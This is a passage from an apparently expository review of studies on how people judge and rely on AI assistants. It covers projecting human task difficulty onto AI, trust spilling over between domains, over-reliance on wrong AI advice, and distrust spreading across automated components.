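The item response theory formula from the previous section fits these assumptions. In it, the chance of a right answer depends on ability a minus difficulty d. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be strong (a = 2) or weak (a = 0). She sees it answer one question that people find either easy (d = −2) or hard (d = 2), then predicts how it will do on a question of medium difficulty (d = 0).

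| What she sees | Chance that the assistant is strong | Expected accuracy on a medium question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 69% |
| A right answer to a hard question | 81% | 81% |
| A right answer to an easy question | 53% | 70% |
| A wrong answer to a hard question | 36% | 64% |
| A wrong answer to an easy question | 13% | 55% |

These would all be sensible reactions to a person's answer. But if the assistant does equally well on questions that people find easy and hard, the difficulty of a question shouldn't change how people react to a right or wrong answer.

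### Maths problems that ChatGPT found equally hard

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which an AI's success didn't depend on how hard people found them. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international maths test for schools, and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. About 95% of adults' answers were right on the easiest tenth of the problems, and 21% on the hardest tenth. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of all the problems right and failed about one in five at every level of difficulty. The problems therefore formed a single domain for ChatGPT, although they wouldn't look that way to a person.

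Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants tried each problem themselves first and earned bonuses for accurate estimates. The first group expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. Participants' estimates explained 39% of the variation in how well people did on different problems, but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

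For every 10 points of difficulty, participants lowered their estimate by nearly 7 points for a person and by about 3 for ChatGPT. The smaller drop for ChatGPT may reflect a higher opinion of its ability more than any doubt that the same things are hard for it, since the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people lowered their estimates for a person by only 3.5 points.

This seems to conflict with the trivia quiz, in which participants who thought they had done badly on a set of questions didn't expect an AI to do worse on it. The quiz mostly tested what each participant happened to know, whereas anyone can see that high-school algebra is harder than primary-school sums. People may expect an AI to struggle with questions they think everyone finds hard, but not with questions they just don't know the answers to themselves.

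Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people react to a single result. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or a person, had solved a very hard problem. They then saw the result on a different problem, either very easy or very hard, and estimated again. The analysis covers 809 participants who judged ChatGPT and 231 who judged a person. In its regression estimates, success on a hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. When participants judged a person, the gaps were about 16 and 11 points.

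Under the updating rule from earlier sections, someone who expects 65% accuracy, and gives that estimate as much weight as 8.3 answers, should raise it by about 4 points after one right answer. Participants who saw a hard success reacted more than three times as strongly. The overreaction probably did some good, because people had underrated ChatGPT on hard problems. It would do harm if it also raised their expectations on easy problems, where they already overrated ChatGPT, but Dreyfuss and Raux didn't ask about those.

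The smaller effect of easy failures has at least two possible explanations, both of which Dreyfuss and Raux discuss. Whether a problem is hard or easy may matter less when judging ability from a failure than from a success. People may also compare the problems directly, and an easy problem has little in common with the very hard one they were judging.

### Why people may use AI for everything or for nothing

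Projection could also affect which tasks people give to an AI. Suppose a manager's staff solve 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while an AI solves 66% of both. She would do best to give the AI only the hard problems. If she projects fully (λ = 1), she won't stick to that:

1. She tries the AI on hard problems and sees it solve 66%, far more than her staff.
2. She concludes that it has more ability than they do. By the formula above, she should then expect it to solve 96% of the easy problems.
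3. She gives it the easy problems as well, and it solves only 66% of them.
4. She looks for a single level of ability that fits both results. The best fit has the AI solving 90% of easy problems and 42% of hard ones, which is still better than her staff on both. She puts the rest down to luck and keeps using the AI for everything.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully never settles on using AI for only one of the two kinds of task, even when that would be best. She may settle on not using AI at all, because she then gets no evidence that could change her mind.

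With this formula and equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the manager keeps using the AI for everything as long as its two success rates add up to more than her staff's. Here the AI's rates add up to 132 and her staff's to 101. She would drop an AI that solved 50% of hard problems and 40% of easy ones, because its rates add up to only 90, even though it would be twice as good as her staff at hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that as AI improves, projection first delays its adoption and then leads people to use it too widely.

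Using the AI too widely reduces the manager's right answers less than not using it. On ten problems of each kind, the best policy gives 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything and 10.1 from relying only on staff.

### What difference does a human-like presentation make?

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this prediction with the same success rates. Participants saw 30 easy and 30 hard maths problems and chose whether a person or an AI should solve each one. They saw every result and earned a small bonus for each success. At the end, they chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind, with more money at stake.

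Some participants met an AI named Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. Dreyfuss and Raux compare this to how companies present ChatGPT and Claude. Other participants met "a black box", which the instructions described without reference to humans. Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project less onto the black box.

| Final choice | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) | p-value |
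|---|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% | 0.016 |
| AI for hard problems only (the best policy) | 55% | 73% | 0.046 |

This was the second of two samples. In the first, with groups of 150 and 159 people, the black box also reduced the share who used AI for everything, but it didn't increase the share who chose the best policy. Many participants had misjudged which set of problems people found harder, so Dreyfuss and Raux ran the experiment again and labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school". The effect on using AI for everything therefore has more support than the effect on choosing the best policy.

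In the larger first sample, participants who initially rated Morgan's expected performance on easy problems 10 points higher than other participants did also rated it about 4.5 points higher on hard ones. For the black box, the difference on hard problems was 1.5 points. After 60 problems, these differences had fallen to about 2.6 points for Morgan and 0.7 for the black box, and the black box's was no longer reliably different from zero. A human-like presentation may therefore increase spillover, at least between easy and hard problems in one subject.

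But projection probably doesn't explain all of the 34%. By the end, participants in the second sample thought on average that Morgan solved 71% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, so most of them seem to have learned that how hard a problem was for people made little difference to Morgan. They also thought people solved 72% of the easy problems, so on those they would have chosen between Morgan and a person almost at random. They had typically seen Morgan attempt about 14 easy problems and people attempt about 16. With so few results, luck alone would make Morgan look at least as good as people on easy problems to roughly a quarter of participants.

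Participants also expected less from the black box at the start, predicting that it would solve 75% of easy problems, compared with 89% for Morgan. The difference in using AI for everything remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for these expectations. But the words "black box" may make people cautious in ways that a question about expected accuracy doesn't capture.

### Mistakes that no person would make

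People may also judge the kind of mistake an AI makes by human standards. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so it typically errs by giving a good answer to the wrong question. One parent asked which car seat was best, and Dewey explained where in the car to install one. Another asked much the same question and got advice on choosing a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person is more likely to make the first mistake.

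The experiment involved 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to conceive. Each saw five real conversations with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. Half of the participants saw understandable mistakes and half saw strange ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally useless. The strange mistakes lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust in Dewey by 75% more.

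Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen strange mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others (p = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, only about 6 people in the first group (1.3%) and 15 in the second (3.3%) used it.

Both groups judged the same chatbot, and most of its answers are very useful, so the people who stopped using it probably gave up a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange mistake is weaker evidence of low ability in an AI than in a person. That is plausible, but they studied only one chatbot. To find out how much a strange mistake should lower trust, they would need to compare several chatbots and check whether those that make strange mistakes are also less accurate overall.

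### Does it matter which tasks an AI gets wrong?

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar prediction by measuring what people would pay to use an AI. The 577 American participants watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and its failures were all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

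Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Each time, participants who bid at least as much as a randomly drawn price paid that price and used the tool, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

Bids fell as the number of errors rose, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, which was not a reliable difference (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had expected a clear gap, partly because earlier studies, including Dreyfuss and Raux's, had found that errors on easy tasks lower people's estimates of a model's accuracy more than errors on hard tasks do.

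The ability model can predict this result, even though it looks like evidence against projection. All participants saw the same ten diagrams, so those who saw the tool fail on simple ones also saw it succeed on complex ones. In the example with the strong and weak assistants, the chance that the assistant is strong is 39% whether it misses only the easy question or only the hard one. Under that formula, failures on easy questions and successes on hard ones cancel exactly, and only the number of errors matters. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single result before they gave their new estimate, so no other result could cancel it.

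The study's results on beliefs are somewhat closer to those of Dreyfuss and Raux. Participants answered questions about how useful they find AI before and after the experiment, and the difficulty of the failed diagrams made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.036). Anthis and colleagues also found that, among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five errors on simple diagrams led to lower bids than five errors on complex ones. That analysis was exploratory, so the result needs confirming.

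The bids may also be too crude to detect a small effect. Someone who had seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten, and expected the same again, should have bid about 45 cents, not 27. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's. The results are compatible with a gap of about 3 cents between bids after simple errors and bids after complex ones, which is as much as two extra errors lowered the bids.

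Anthis and colleagues suggest that people mainly want to know where a tool will fail, whether or not a person would fail there too. People accept that a calculator can only do arithmetic, for example, because they know its limits. The pattern of errors in the researchers' experiment was easy to spot, and they propose testing less obvious ones, such as errors that depend on unusual characters in a diagram's labels. An assistant's weak spots are probably also hard to notice in ordinary use, because users see only its answers to the questions they happen to ask.

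### Do people expect an AI to choose as they would?

Some questions people ask an assistant have no right answer, such as how much of a building budget to hold back for surprises. People seem to project onto AI on these questions too. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, Kevin He, Ran Shorrer and Mengjia Xia asked 300 people to make nine choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, and then to predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o chatbot would choose on a user's behalf.

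Participants expected the AI to choose much as people do. Given 100 tokens to share with a stranger, they gave away 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. Across the nine problems, their average prediction was only 8% to 20% of the way from the average human choice to the AI's actual choice.

Participants also projected their own preferences onto the AI. For each extra token someone gave away in that problem, they expected the AI to give about a third of a token more. Their generosity also predicted what they expected the AI to do in a problem they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't simply repeating their earlier answers. People with more experience of AI projected about as much as everyone else.

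The paper includes a model of the loss this can cause. If someone's ideal choice differs from the average person's by θ, and the AI makes the average person's choice for her, she loses θ². If she assumes the AI shares a fraction ρ of that difference, she expects to lose only (1 − ρ)²θ². In the experiment, ρ averaged about 0.4, so she would foresee only about 36% of the loss and let the AI decide too often. For example, a programmer who dreads going over budget might assume that her AI assistant's plan is as cautious as her own would be.

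### Is human difficulty a good guide in 2026?

Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error. Someone who knows little about an AI needs a starting assumption, and using one that works for people lets her draw conclusions from only a few results. Whether those conclusions are right depends on how closely what is hard for AI matches what is hard for people, and results from the ChatGPT of 2023 are too old to establish that for today's models.

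Even then, the link between human difficulty and chatbot performance varied by model. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same maths problems to two other chatbots. GPT-4 solved nearly all of them, so its success rate could vary little with how hard people found them. Google's Bard tended to do worse on problems people found harder, solving about three quarters of the easiest and roughly half of the hardest.

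More recent studies suggest that, among tasks of the same kind, difficulty for people can be a useful guide to difficulty for AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses the time a software task takes skilled people to predict whether an AI will complete it, and the predictions fit fairly well. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. But the strongest models can also solve many puzzles that people get wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong.

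The pattern also depends on a model's training. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on code that was deliberately hard to read. Models trained to reason step by step tended to fail where people did, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while those trained mainly for coding or following instructions showed almost no such tendency.

Human difficulty is a much poorer guide to AI performance when comparing different kinds of task. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that 23 language models averaged 100% on addition but did badly at counting the zeros in a large grid, which people find less demanding than addition. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of visual puzzle in *An Exam for Active Observers*, all of which people solve easily. The negative correlation between people's and models' accuracy on Humanity's First Exam fits this pattern, although Kelly and colleagues'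 choice of questions may exaggerate the mismatch.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it pooled studies of language models that mark pupils' short answers. The models weren't reliably worse at marking the questions on which human markers disagreed, and the paper warns against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty."

The mismatch between what is hard for models and what is hard for people may grow as models improve. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a model's internal activity to estimate which competition maths problems it was likely to get wrong. The more the model reasoned, the less these estimates correlated with how hard the problems were for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models tend to agree with one another about which exam questions are difficult, but their ratings tend not to match students' results. Asking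 an assistant what people would find hard may therefore not help much.

The programmer can therefore reasonably expect her assistant to do worse on a long coding job than on a short one. But she has much less reason to expect it to be good at planning building work just because most people find that easier than writing code.

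## Do people follow AI advice more in a weak domain after seeing it succeed elsewhere?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether seeing an AI succeed in one domain makes people follow its advice more in a weaker one. An experimenter could let only some participants watch an AI succeed at one kind of task, then compare how often each group follows its advice on a task it is bad at. Jones and colleagues measured how often people followed a language model with a good record, but their questions all came from a single domain. Dreyfuss and Raux measured how often people chose an AI over a person, but they used only maths problems.

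The closest study, by Biswas and colleagues, gave people one AI and three quite different tasks. It measured both what people believed about the AI and how often they relied on it, but its evidence of spillover concerns only their beliefs.

### One assistant, three tasks

The 240 participants, all American adults, did ten rounds each of three tasks: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day trip, and answering everyday questions about pictures. Biswas and colleagues scripted the AI's answers so that it got 30% of the grammar questions right, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. They randomly assigned each person to one of the six possible task orders.

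In every round, participants chose whether to answer the question themselves or let the AI answer it, without first seeing the AI's answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right. They earned £2.25 plus up to £3 for good performance. In total, participants made 7,200 decisions.

This is delegation, which isn't quite the same as taking advice, because people couldn't review the AI's answer and reject it. Delegating the grammar task to the AI was a poor choice. Each sentence was either correct or incorrect, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

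### How much of the belief carried over?

People who thought better of the AI at the end of one task also expected more of it at the start of the next. In the main model, a belief 10 points higher after one task was associated with an expectation about 3 points higher before the next. In a simpler model that pools everyone's answers, the figure was 4.3 points.

But people's general opinion of AI could produce that slope even if nobody carried anything over, just as it could produce some of the correlation between topics in the trivia quiz. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation had starting expectations about 8 points higher on average.

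Biswas and colleagues ran several versions of the analysis, and the differences between them are informative.

| What predicts the expectation before the next task | Rise per 10 points | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after the previous task, everyone pooled | 4.3 | Yes |
| The same, with an estimated baseline for each person | 3.0 | Yes |
| The same, comparing each person only with themselves | 0.4 | No |
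| The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task, with belief also in the model | 0.2 | No |
| The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task, without belief | 0.9 | Yes |

The slope shrinks as the analysis allows more fully for differences between people. The main result, in the second row, comes from a model that gives each person a baseline but assumes these baselines are unrelated to how highly people rated the AI on the previous task. That can't be right if some people are more trusting in general. The third row, from an appendix, drops this assumption, and the slope almost disappears. The paper also reports that the slope remains after controlling for AI literacy and for how much people enjoy thinking, but those controls leave out general trust in automation, the trait most likely to bias the slope.

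The third row is probably too low. Suppose someone happens to write 80 instead of 70 for her expectation before the second task. Because people revise their beliefs slowly, her belief after that task will probably be higher too. If her expectation before the third task is back to normal, then in the analysis her belief goes up and her next expectation goes down. With only two observations per person, that can hide a real spillover. The first two rows are likely to be too high, so none of the three settles how much people carried over.

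### Why the AI's actual accuracy matters in one model and not in another

The last two rows of the table seem to contradict each other. In the text, Biswas and colleagues say they got the 0.2 by replacing people's beliefs with the AI's actual accuracy, and they conclude that subjective impressions matter and objective performance doesn't. But the appendix table for that model still includes the belief, so the model tests whether the AI's accuracy made any difference among people who had ended up with the same opinion of it. This is a bit like testing whether rain makes roads slippery by comparing only equally wet roads. If accuracy affects the next expectation by changing people's opinion of the AI, holding that opinion fixed removes the effect.

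The other model leaves the belief out, and in that model the AI's accuracy on the previous task had a clear effect. The paper also mentions this result and gives much the same explanation as above, that performance matters to the extent that people notice it, so the two results are compatible.

The 0.9 is the most useful number in the table because general trust can't explain it. People didn't choose the order of their tasks, so trusting and sceptical people were about equally likely to come from a task on which the AI had done well. Coming from the picture questions, where the AI was right 90% of the time, instead of the grammar questions, where it was right 30% of the time, raised how well people expected the AI to do on the next task by about 5 points, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 8.

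Even that estimate combines results from the second and third tasks. By the third task, everyone had seen the AI do the other two, and only the order differed. For example, people about to plan trips had all seen it do well on pictures and badly on grammar, in one order or the other. If people remember the whole record and not just the latest part, any effect should come mainly from the second task, where it would be larger than 5 points.

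A more basic problem with attributing the 5 points to accuracy is that the AI was always bad at grammar and always good at pictures, so the effect of seeing it fail can't be separated from the effect of seeing it fail *at grammar*. People may think grammar is easy for a computer, so failing at it would look especially bad. Or answering picture questions may just make people feel good about AI.

Varying which task the AI was good at would have solved this. Biswas and colleagues considered shuffling the accuracy levels across participants but rejected the idea. They argued that each person would then see only one accuracy level per task, and that following beliefs from task to task requires observing the same person at several levels. But each person also saw only one level per task in the design they used. They could have kept all three tasks and all three levels for everyone, and made grammar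 the strong task for a third of the participants.

### Was it more than the record justified?

The regression formula for justified spillover gives a rough idea of how much carry-over would have been reasonable. This again assumes that people hold their initial view of the AI as firmly as if it came from 8.3 earlier answers. Seeing the AI get 90% of ten answers right, instead of 30%, should make their estimate of its accuracy on that task 33 points higher. If the correlation between tasks (ρ) is 0.5, their expectation for a second task should be about 16 points higher. Before the third task, the order of the first two shouldn't matter, so the average difference across the second and third tasks should be about 8 points.

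The participants' 5 points would be about right if ρ were 0.3, or anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.5 given the margin of error. The correlations among current AI models on public benchmarks are probably at or above the top of that range, so on this evidence people generalised about as much as they should have, or a bit less. The figure for ρ is rough because it depends on the 8.3, which is only a convenient assumption.

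In this experiment, though, carrying any expectation over between tasks misled people. An AI that had just done well on pictures was bound to do worse on the next task, and one that had just failed at grammar was bound to do better. Someone who knew the design would have lowered her expectation by 5 points for every 10 points of accuracy she had just seen, but the participants had no way of knowing it.

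### How long a wrong expectation lasts

A mistaken expectation does little harm if people correct it quickly. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues asked everyone before each task what they would think of the AI if its next answer was right, and if it was wrong. They used these answers to work out how firmly each person held their initial belief, and so how far Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence) would move it after each result. People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule would have moved them (0.52 of the distance).

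Some of that shortfall may not be real. The benchmark comes from people's noisy guesses about their own future opinions, and noise in a predictor flattens the slope. The strictest quality checks left only 3,430 updates for the analysis. Looser checks gave similar results (0.47 to 0.49), but they don't remove the noise.

If people do update at half speed, the expectations they carry over from another domain will last longer. If an initial belief carries as much weight as 8.3 answers, ten checked answers should shrink a 5-point gap between two people's expectations to a little over 2 points. At half speed, the gap would still be nearly 4 points. Both figures assume that people see the correct answer after every question, which the programmer won't when she asks about plaster.

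### From belief to delegation

People whose expectations of the AI were 10 points higher had about 20% higher odds of delegating to it. Among people with the same expectations of the AI, those who were 10 points more confident in themselves had about 14% lower odds of delegating.

Biswas and colleagues don't report whether people delegated more in a weak task after a strong one, but we can estimate what they would have found by combining the two results. If doing the picture questions beforehand, instead of the grammar questions, raises the next expectation by 5 points, and 5 points raise the odds of delegating by about 10%, then someone who would have delegated half the time will delegate about 52% of the time. This assumes that beliefs affect delegation, which the experiment doesn't show because it measured beliefs without manipulating them.

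The task itself made a much bigger difference. Among people with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, the odds of delegating were more than three times as high for picture questions as for grammar. People may have felt they could judge a sentence for themselves. Biswas and colleagues suggest this is also why belief had its strongest effect on grammar, where delegation wasn't already high.

The data would allow a limited direct test of spillover in behaviour. About 80 people did the grammar task first, before seeing how the AI performed, and about 40 did it immediately after watching the AI get 90% of the picture questions right. The test would compare how often the two groups delegated their first few sentences. But 120 people are far too few to detect a true difference of only 2 or 3 percentage points. An experiment that counted only each person's first decision would need nearly 7,000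 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

So spillover within half an hour of short tasks is probably small. It might be larger after someone has seen an AI write good code for a year.

### Consultants with a persuasive assistant

The best-known evidence that people rely on AI where it is weak comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave consultants the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. The model is long out of date, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but they are still useful for understanding how people respond when AI fails.

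About half of the 758 consultants worked on ideas for a new shoe and how to market it, a task GPT-4 did well. Graders rated the work of those who used it at least 30% higher than the work of those who didn't. The other half advised an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers built this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the accompanying interviews contained details that changed the answer.

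Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants picked the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had only GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received some training in how to use it. So about a sixth of the consultants who would have been right without GPT-4 were wrong with it, and with the training, nearly 30% were. These are net figures, since GPT-4 may have helped a few. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups was only borderline significant, so it isn't clear that the training did harm.

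Nobody in the experiment saw GPT-4 succeed at one task and then used it on the other, so it doesn't reproduce the programmer's problem, despite looking similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues assigned each consultant to either the shoes or the brands, and everyone first did a warm-up task without AI. Some of the consultants who followed GPT-4 on brands had no doubt been impressed by it at other things, but we can't distinguish them from consultants who would have followed any fluent advisor. The experiment would have answered the question if half of the brand group had done the shoe task with GPT-4 first.

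The consultants may not have followed GPT-4's advice in the sense of weighing it and believing it. They also spent less time on the problem, 18% less with GPT-4 alone and 30% less with GPT-4 and the training. Someone who reads the interviews less carefully because a draft is already on the screen can miss the crucial detail without forming a view about the AI's skill at brand strategy.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model to show how overrating an AI can reduce a worker's output. The worker divides a limited amount of effort among projects. As the AI improves, she takes on more projects and puts less effort into each. A better AI always raises her total output if she judges it correctly, but if she overrates it, she puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a better AI lowers her total output. The model has no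 separate domains and no data from real people. But it suggests that spillover could hurt the programmer even if she never adopts a bad estimate, because she might not bother to ask the builders for theirs.

One result of the consulting experiment comes closer to showing spillover. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored the brand recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness, and they gave higher scores to consultants who had used GPT-4, even those whose recommendation was wrong. GPT-4 was good at the writing and bad at the analysis, and a reader who saw both in the same document could easily take the good writing as a sign of good analysis. The study doesn't show whether the consultants themselves did so.

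### Following an AI with no record at all

People also follow bad AI advice without having seen any track record for the AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong on these questions. All participants could choose not to answer.

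With no money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. The fall in accuracy understates the harm, because people with AI also gave wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have declined to answer. In the last of the five experiments, where the AI's answer simply appeared on the screen, people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI and 1% with it, and were wrong 38% of the time without AI and 92% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it.

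Financial incentives helped a little. When a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, people in the last experiment who saw the AI's answers got 14% right instead of 7%. They would still have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know this, since nobody told them which model they were using and they never found out the correct answers. When the researchers tried the same questions on three leading models, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right, so it wasn't foolish to expect an AI to know about films.

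All six questions belong to one domain, and participants didn't see the model do well at anything beforehand. The study therefore measures how much people may over-rely on an AI without seeing a good record in the experiment. Any study of spillover has to subtract this baseline. If 92% of answers are already wrong, seeing the AI answer correctly on another subject may not add many more errors. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people would respond the same way to an AI that is usually right.

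The initial trust could be spillover from years of using other AI systems for other things. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people used an AI to help them spot lies in transcripts from a game show. When the AI was poor and nobody told them so, they did worse than they would have done alone, partly because of what they expected AI to be able to do. This supports the idea that higher expectations lead people to rely on AI more, but it doesn't show what raised those expectations.

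### "Amazing in this domain"

The cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook has described spillover as people seeing AI do extraordinary things and thinking that "because it's amazing in this domain, it will be amazing in another." He was discussing his own experiment, which UC Merced describes in *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (UC Merced, 2024).

Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of photos, each labeled friend or enemy, and then had to remember whether a particular target was a friend or an enemy and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds about two thirds of the time and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, even though the researchers had told them that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong.

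The random advice had a striking amount of influence, but participants hadn't seen the robot succeed in another domain, and they didn't find out whether its advice on the targets was right. Holbrook may be correct about why they gave in, but the experiment wasn't set up to test his interpretation. Participants may also have given in because they had seen each photo for less than a second and the robot sounded as if it had seen it better.

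### Unfamiliar cases within one task

An AI can also be weaker within the same subject, on cases unlike the ones it learned from. Chiang and Yin studied this in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021). *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports their surprising finding that people relied on a model more for such cases, where it performed worse.

This extra reliance isn't necessarily a mistake, even though carrying trust over would only keep reliance the same, because unfamiliar cases may be harder for people too. Suppose a person and a model both have errors with a standard deviation of 10 on ordinary cases, so the best weight on the model's advice is 0.5. If unfamiliar cases raise the standard deviation to 15 for the model and 20 for the person, the best weight rises to 0.64, even though the model has become less accurate. We can't call the extra reliance excessive without knowing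 how much less accurate people became.

*Warnings and Endorsements* deals with that problem by working out the best response for each kind of case. Participants adjusted an AI's predictions for ordinary cases, outliers, or a mixture of the two. Outliers needed larger adjustments, but people who saw a mixture adjusted both kinds by too similar an amount. On average, their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best ones than the answers of people who saw only one kind.

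Unlike nearly all the others, this experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI only where it was weak. It shows that seeing an AI both where it is strong and where it is weak can make people use its advice less well, and it measures how people used the advice rather than their stated opinions of it. But it involved only one prediction task, and the mixture may have confused people without increasing their trust in the AI. A change of subject is also much easier to notice than an outlier, so the result may not carry over to AI advice on a different subject.

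Most studies that span several fields compare the fields with one another, rather than following the same person from a field in which the AI has done well into one in which it does badly. For example, *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (September 2026) describes work comparing what makes people trust AI in healthcare, finance and law, and finds that the reasons vary by field.

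## Do failures spread across domains more than successes do?

If good code can raise the programmer's trust in her assistant's building advice, a bad building estimate may also lower her trust in its code. Psychologists have studied how distrust spreads in this way since the 1990s. They began with people supervising machinery that had several automated parts, and later studied people who read about one algorithm's mistake and then judged a different algorithm. Many conclude that distrust spreads easily, but few tested whether trust spreads as easily.

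### One bad gauge among good ones

Suppose one automated part of a system starts to fail. An operator who loses trust only in that part has component-specific trust. If she also loses trust in the parts that still work, she has system-wide trust.

In 1996, Muir and Moray published experiments in which people supervised a simulated pasteurising plant. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. An assistant that writes code and estimates building times is more like one component with two functions than like two components, so this result suggests that distrust would spread. (Muir and Moray also thought that trust in a machine starts as faith and only later rests on its predictability. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, report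 that they had failed to replicate that, but it is a separate finding.)

Later studies also found that distrust spread between separate components. Keller and Rice (2010), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people steer a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with an automated aid that warned of faults. The aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, depending on the condition. People trusted a reliable aid less when the other was unreliable.

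With only two gauges, the unreliable aid makes up half the system. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight, with one aid that was right 70% of the time and seven that were always right. Distrust still spread to the reliable aids. The eight aids had an average reliability of 96%, so an operator who judged them all by that average would have little reason to doubt the seven good ones.

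*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used the same arrangement of eight gauges and found that false alarms damaged reliance on the good aids more than missed faults did. One likely reason is that a false alarm is hard to overlook, because the operator checks the gauge and finds nothing wrong. A building estimate that turns out wrong months later is more like a missed fault.

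Imagining a fault in one device can also lower people's trust in others. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 Americans to picture a flight, and told about half of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. This group trusted the masks less than those who pictured an uneventful flight, and also had less trust in other devices on the plane, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. In a second study, 120 people imagined driving a hire car. About half were told that the low-fuel light came on when the tank was nearly full, and they also had less trust in other devices, such as the brakes. The main statistical tests average over all the devices, including the faulty one, so they don't show how much of the lost trust was in the other devices.

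Some of that spillover is sensible. If a car's fuel light is faulty, a careless mechanic may be to blame, and the same mechanic may have been careless with the brakes. The gauge experiments are better evidence that people distrust other aids too much after one fails, because participants could see that the other aids were always right.

### Why some people keep their distrust in one place

Researchers have had trouble stopping distrust of one component from spreading to the rest of a system. In one experiment, feedback on every component helped people tell good ones from bad, but the bad one still lowered their trust in the rest. In another, people supervising four drones treated them much alike, even though the drones differed in colour, size and wing shape.

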